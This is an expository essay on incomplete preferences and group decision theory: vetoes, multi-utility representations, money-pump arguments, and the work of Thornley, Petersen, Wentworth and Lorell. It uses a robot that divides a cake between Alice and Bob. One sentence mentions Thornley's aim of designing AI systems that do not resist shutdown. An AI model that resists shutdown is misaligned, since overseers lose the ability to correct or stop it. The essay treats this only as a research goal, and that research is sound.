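The simplest agent without weights gives every utility function a veto. It leaves its current situation only for one that is better by at least one function and worse by none. If the robot works this way, it will switch from tossing a coin for the whole cake to halving it, because both Alice and Bob expect to gain. It won't switch from halving the cake to giving Alice all of it, or back.

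This robot has *incomplete preferences*. It doesn't prefer halving the cake to giving it all to Alice, or the reverse, but it isn't indifferent either. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley distinguishes indifference from a *preferential gap* by whether a small improvement to one option settles the choice. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills, you will prefer whichever pot gains an extra dollar. But if you have a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may not make you prefer it. The robot has a preferential gap because adding a cherry for Alice, which turns (30, 0) into (31, 0), still doesn't win Bob's approval.

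Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about completeness, and Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory that parallels theirs but lets some options be incomparable. According to *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021), Aumann found completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". In a correction, Aumann (1964) withdrew one of the theorems as originally stated, but kept it for preferences defined by a finite number of linear functions, such as those of Alice and Bob's robot, which has two utility functions.

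Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, proved a general result for lotteries over a compact set of prizes. If an agent satisfies the standard axioms apart from completeness, there is a set of utility functions such that

the agent likes L at least as much as M if and only if E[U; L] ≥ E[U; M] for every U in the set.

This is a *multi-utility representation*. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) points out that we can think of such an agent as following the unanimous view of several complete preferences, and that sometimes the decision-maker does consist of several agents. A hesitant individual and a committee with vetoes can therefore have the same preferences.

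The set of utility functions isn't quite unique. If we add A + B to a set that contains Alice's function A and Bob's function B, no preference changes, because whenever both functions rank one option above another, so does their sum. The same is true of every other weighted sum with non-negative weights. We can therefore think of the robot as considering every possible pair of weights and acting only when every pair gives the same answer. Merging the functions means choosing one pair. The robot could also just narrow the range of weights. If it considered only weights on Alice between 0.4 and 0.6, halving the cake would always score 20 and giving it all to one person would score at most 18, so the robot would halve the cake without needing an exact weight.

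### What a veto costs

Suppose someone is about to offer the robot one of two swaps, with equal probability. The first would change Alice's utility by +3 and Bob's by −1, and the second would do the reverse. The robot has four policies that don't randomise:

| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only the first | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only the second | −0.5 | 1.5 |
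| Accept either | 1 | 1 |

If Alice and Bob can veto each swap when it arrives, Bob blocks the first and Alice blocks the second, so neither gains anything. If they commit the robot to accept either swap, each expects to gain 1. A robot that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities accepts either swap if Alice's weight is between 1/4 and 3/4.

They can get this result without agreeing on a weight. They can keep their vetoes but apply them to whole policies instead of single swaps, since both prefer accepting either swap to refusing both. But they must commit to the policy, because if the second swap arrives, Alice will want her veto back, just as the loser of the bet on the cake's colour wants to cancel it.

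If 90% of offers were of the first kind, accepting everything would give Bob an expected loss of 0.6. The robot could instead accept every offer of the second kind and a randomly chosen fifth of the first kind. Alice would then expect 0.18 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.44, and Bob would expect 0.1 × 3 − 0.18 × 1 = 0.12, so both would still gain.

### Committees that sign contracts

The researcher John Wentworth defended committees of this kind. He argued that a market of traders, each with a utility function, can be impossible to exploit even though the market as a whole has none, and that we can model any such system as a committee. Four years later he changed his mind, and explained why with David Lorell in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023).

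In one example, John and David have to share a pizza. They receive a few random offers to change its topping, and either can veto a change.

| Utility for | Cheese | Anchovy | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any offer to replace mushroom with anchovy, and David vetoes any offer to replace anchovy with pepperoni. Suppose they sign a contract in which each gives up that veto. The change from mushroom to anchovy is worth +2 to David and −1 to John, and the change from anchovy to pepperoni is worth −1 to David and +2 to John. If both changes happen equally often, each pair amounts to a change from mushroom to pepperoni, and both people gain 1. If one change would happen more often, the contract can allow it only with a certain probability, so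 that they end up with anchovy as often as before.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a committee can always gain from such a contract if it prefers one option to another and can't compare a third with either. If no three options are related this way, a utility function can describe the committee's preferences. So a committee that signs every worthwhile contract ends up acting like a single utility maximiser. They add that if markets don't act like a single agent, as most economists believe, someone could get rich by arranging the missing contracts.

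They present this as a sketch and list its weak points. John and David judge each offer only by its immediate result, yet they sign the contract for the sake of later results. They also have to agree on which offers are likely. The weighted-sum theorem supports the sketch if the committee can commit to any policy and its members share a prior. If their priors differ, the weights shift as the offers come in, and the committee doesn't act like an agent with one utility function over pizzas.

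### Incomplete preferences without losses

A *money pump* is a series of trades that leaves an agent paying for something it could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that rational preferences must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including completeness. Suppose the robot is about to give Alice the whole cake with a cherry, for (31, 0). It can switch to halving the plain cake, for (20, 20), and then to giving Alice the whole plain cake, for (30, 0). If it may pick either option when it has no preference between them, it may make both switches and lose the cherry without gaining anything.

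Thornley replies that the robot's preferences don't force it to make both trades. It can follow the rule of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After switching to half the cake, it refuses the plain whole cake because that is worse than the cake it gave up. If an agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead, this rule protects it from every money pump for completeness and never makes it act against a preference. Thornley's title refers to the common claim that agents must either maximise expected utility or follow dominated strategies. None of the theorems usually cited for this claim establish it. The complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes complete preferences.

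The two swaps are a harder test. Thornley's rule doesn't stop the robot from refusing both, because neither swap is better for both people than ending up with (0, 0). Whether refusing is a mistake depends on how an agent with incomplete preferences should compare gambles. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, discuss two principles that give different answers. Under *Statewise Maximality*, you needn't prefer the alternative to a gamble that is certain not to give you a worse outcome, so refusing both swaps is permissible. Under *Stochastic Dominance*, only the chances of each outcome matter. Suppose one gamble gives you the egg on heads and the album on tails, and another gives you the album and a dollar on heads and the egg and a dollar on tails. You can't compare the results however the coin lands, but Stochastic Dominance requires you to prefer the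 second gamble because it offers the same chances of slightly better prizes.

We don't need to settle this for Alice and Bob. Each ranks gambles by expected utility, and each expects 1 more unit of utility from a robot that will accept either swap than from one that refuses both. A robot that refuses both therefore fails both of its principals, even if there is no single swap that both wanted.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) extends Thornley's defence to uncertain cases like this one. The agent ranks whole plans, discards any that another plan dominates, and follows one of the rest. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. In the swap example, it would rule out refusing both swaps. The agent must also remember which plan it chose. If it chose a new plan at each offer, it could refuse the first swap as part of a plan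 to accept only the second, then refuse the second as part of a plan to accept only the first. Each plan is undominated, but the agent would end up accepting neither swap.

Petersen thinks an agent that follows such a plan still has incomplete preferences, and compares it to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it was equally free to choose the water. If options turn up that the agent had never considered, its earlier choices may settle some of its later ones, but Petersen proves that there are always some options it never comes to rank. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the rule merely completes the preferences at the first step.

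The commenter is right about what the agent does after that step, because by the weighted-sum theorem its plan maximises some weighted sum, and an observer could find weights that fit. But as Petersen says, the agent's preferences didn't determine those weights, since the same agent might have chosen a plan with different ones. This matters to Thornley, who needs preferential gaps to last because he hopes to use them to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down. For Alice and Bob, an arbitrary choice between undominated plans is less attractive. Accepting only the first swap is undominated, but it leaves Bob worse off than refusing both. He would want a say in which plan the robot picks, which brings back the problem of setting the weights.

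### Groups whose members withhold judgment

So far, only the robot has had incomplete preferences, but Alice and Bob may also be unsure what they want. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) extends Harsanyi's theorem to groups in which each member, and the group itself, has a set of utility functions. If the group follows every unanimous preference, each of its utility functions must be a weighted sum of one function from each member's set.

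This still lets the group be more decisive than its members. Suppose Alice and Bob are planning a holiday together. Both give staying at home a utility of 0 and a week in the mountains a utility of 1, but they can only place a week at the beach somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7. Neither can therefore compare the beach with an even chance of the mountains or staying at home, which is worth 0.5. The group could settle on 0.6 for the beach and prefer it to the gamble. This would not violate a unanimous preference, because neither of them can rank the two options.

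*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) adds a condition called Pareto\*, which says that if no member thinks L is at least as good as M, the group mustn't think so either. Alice and Bob don't rank the beach and the gamble in either direction, so the group must withhold judgment too. If Alice prefers M and Bob can't decide, the group may prefer M or withhold judgment, but it can't rank L at least as high as M.

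They prove that a group satisfies Pareto\* if and only if, for every way of picking one utility function from each member's set, at least one of the group's functions is a weighted sum of those picked. The weights can't be negative or all zero. The theorem assumes that there are two outcomes that all the members' functions rank the same way, as they all rank the mountains above staying at home.

The ordinary Pareto condition excludes utility functions that don't come from the members, and Pareto\* prevents the group from discarding combinations that do. If all the members have the same set of utility functions and the group meets both conditions, the group must have that set too, up to rescaling. Alice and Bob's group must therefore consider every value from 0.4 to 0.7 for the beach. Pareto\* doesn't prevent every kind of merging, though. If Alice had a single utility function and Bob had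 several, the group could satisfy both conditions by adopting Alice's function and giving Bob no weight.

When every member has complete preferences, as Alice and Bob do about the cake, there is only one combination of utility functions to consider. The group must then use one or more weighted sums of their two functions and nothing else. It can use a single pair of weights, a range of pairs, or every pair, in which case it acts only when Alice and Bob agree.
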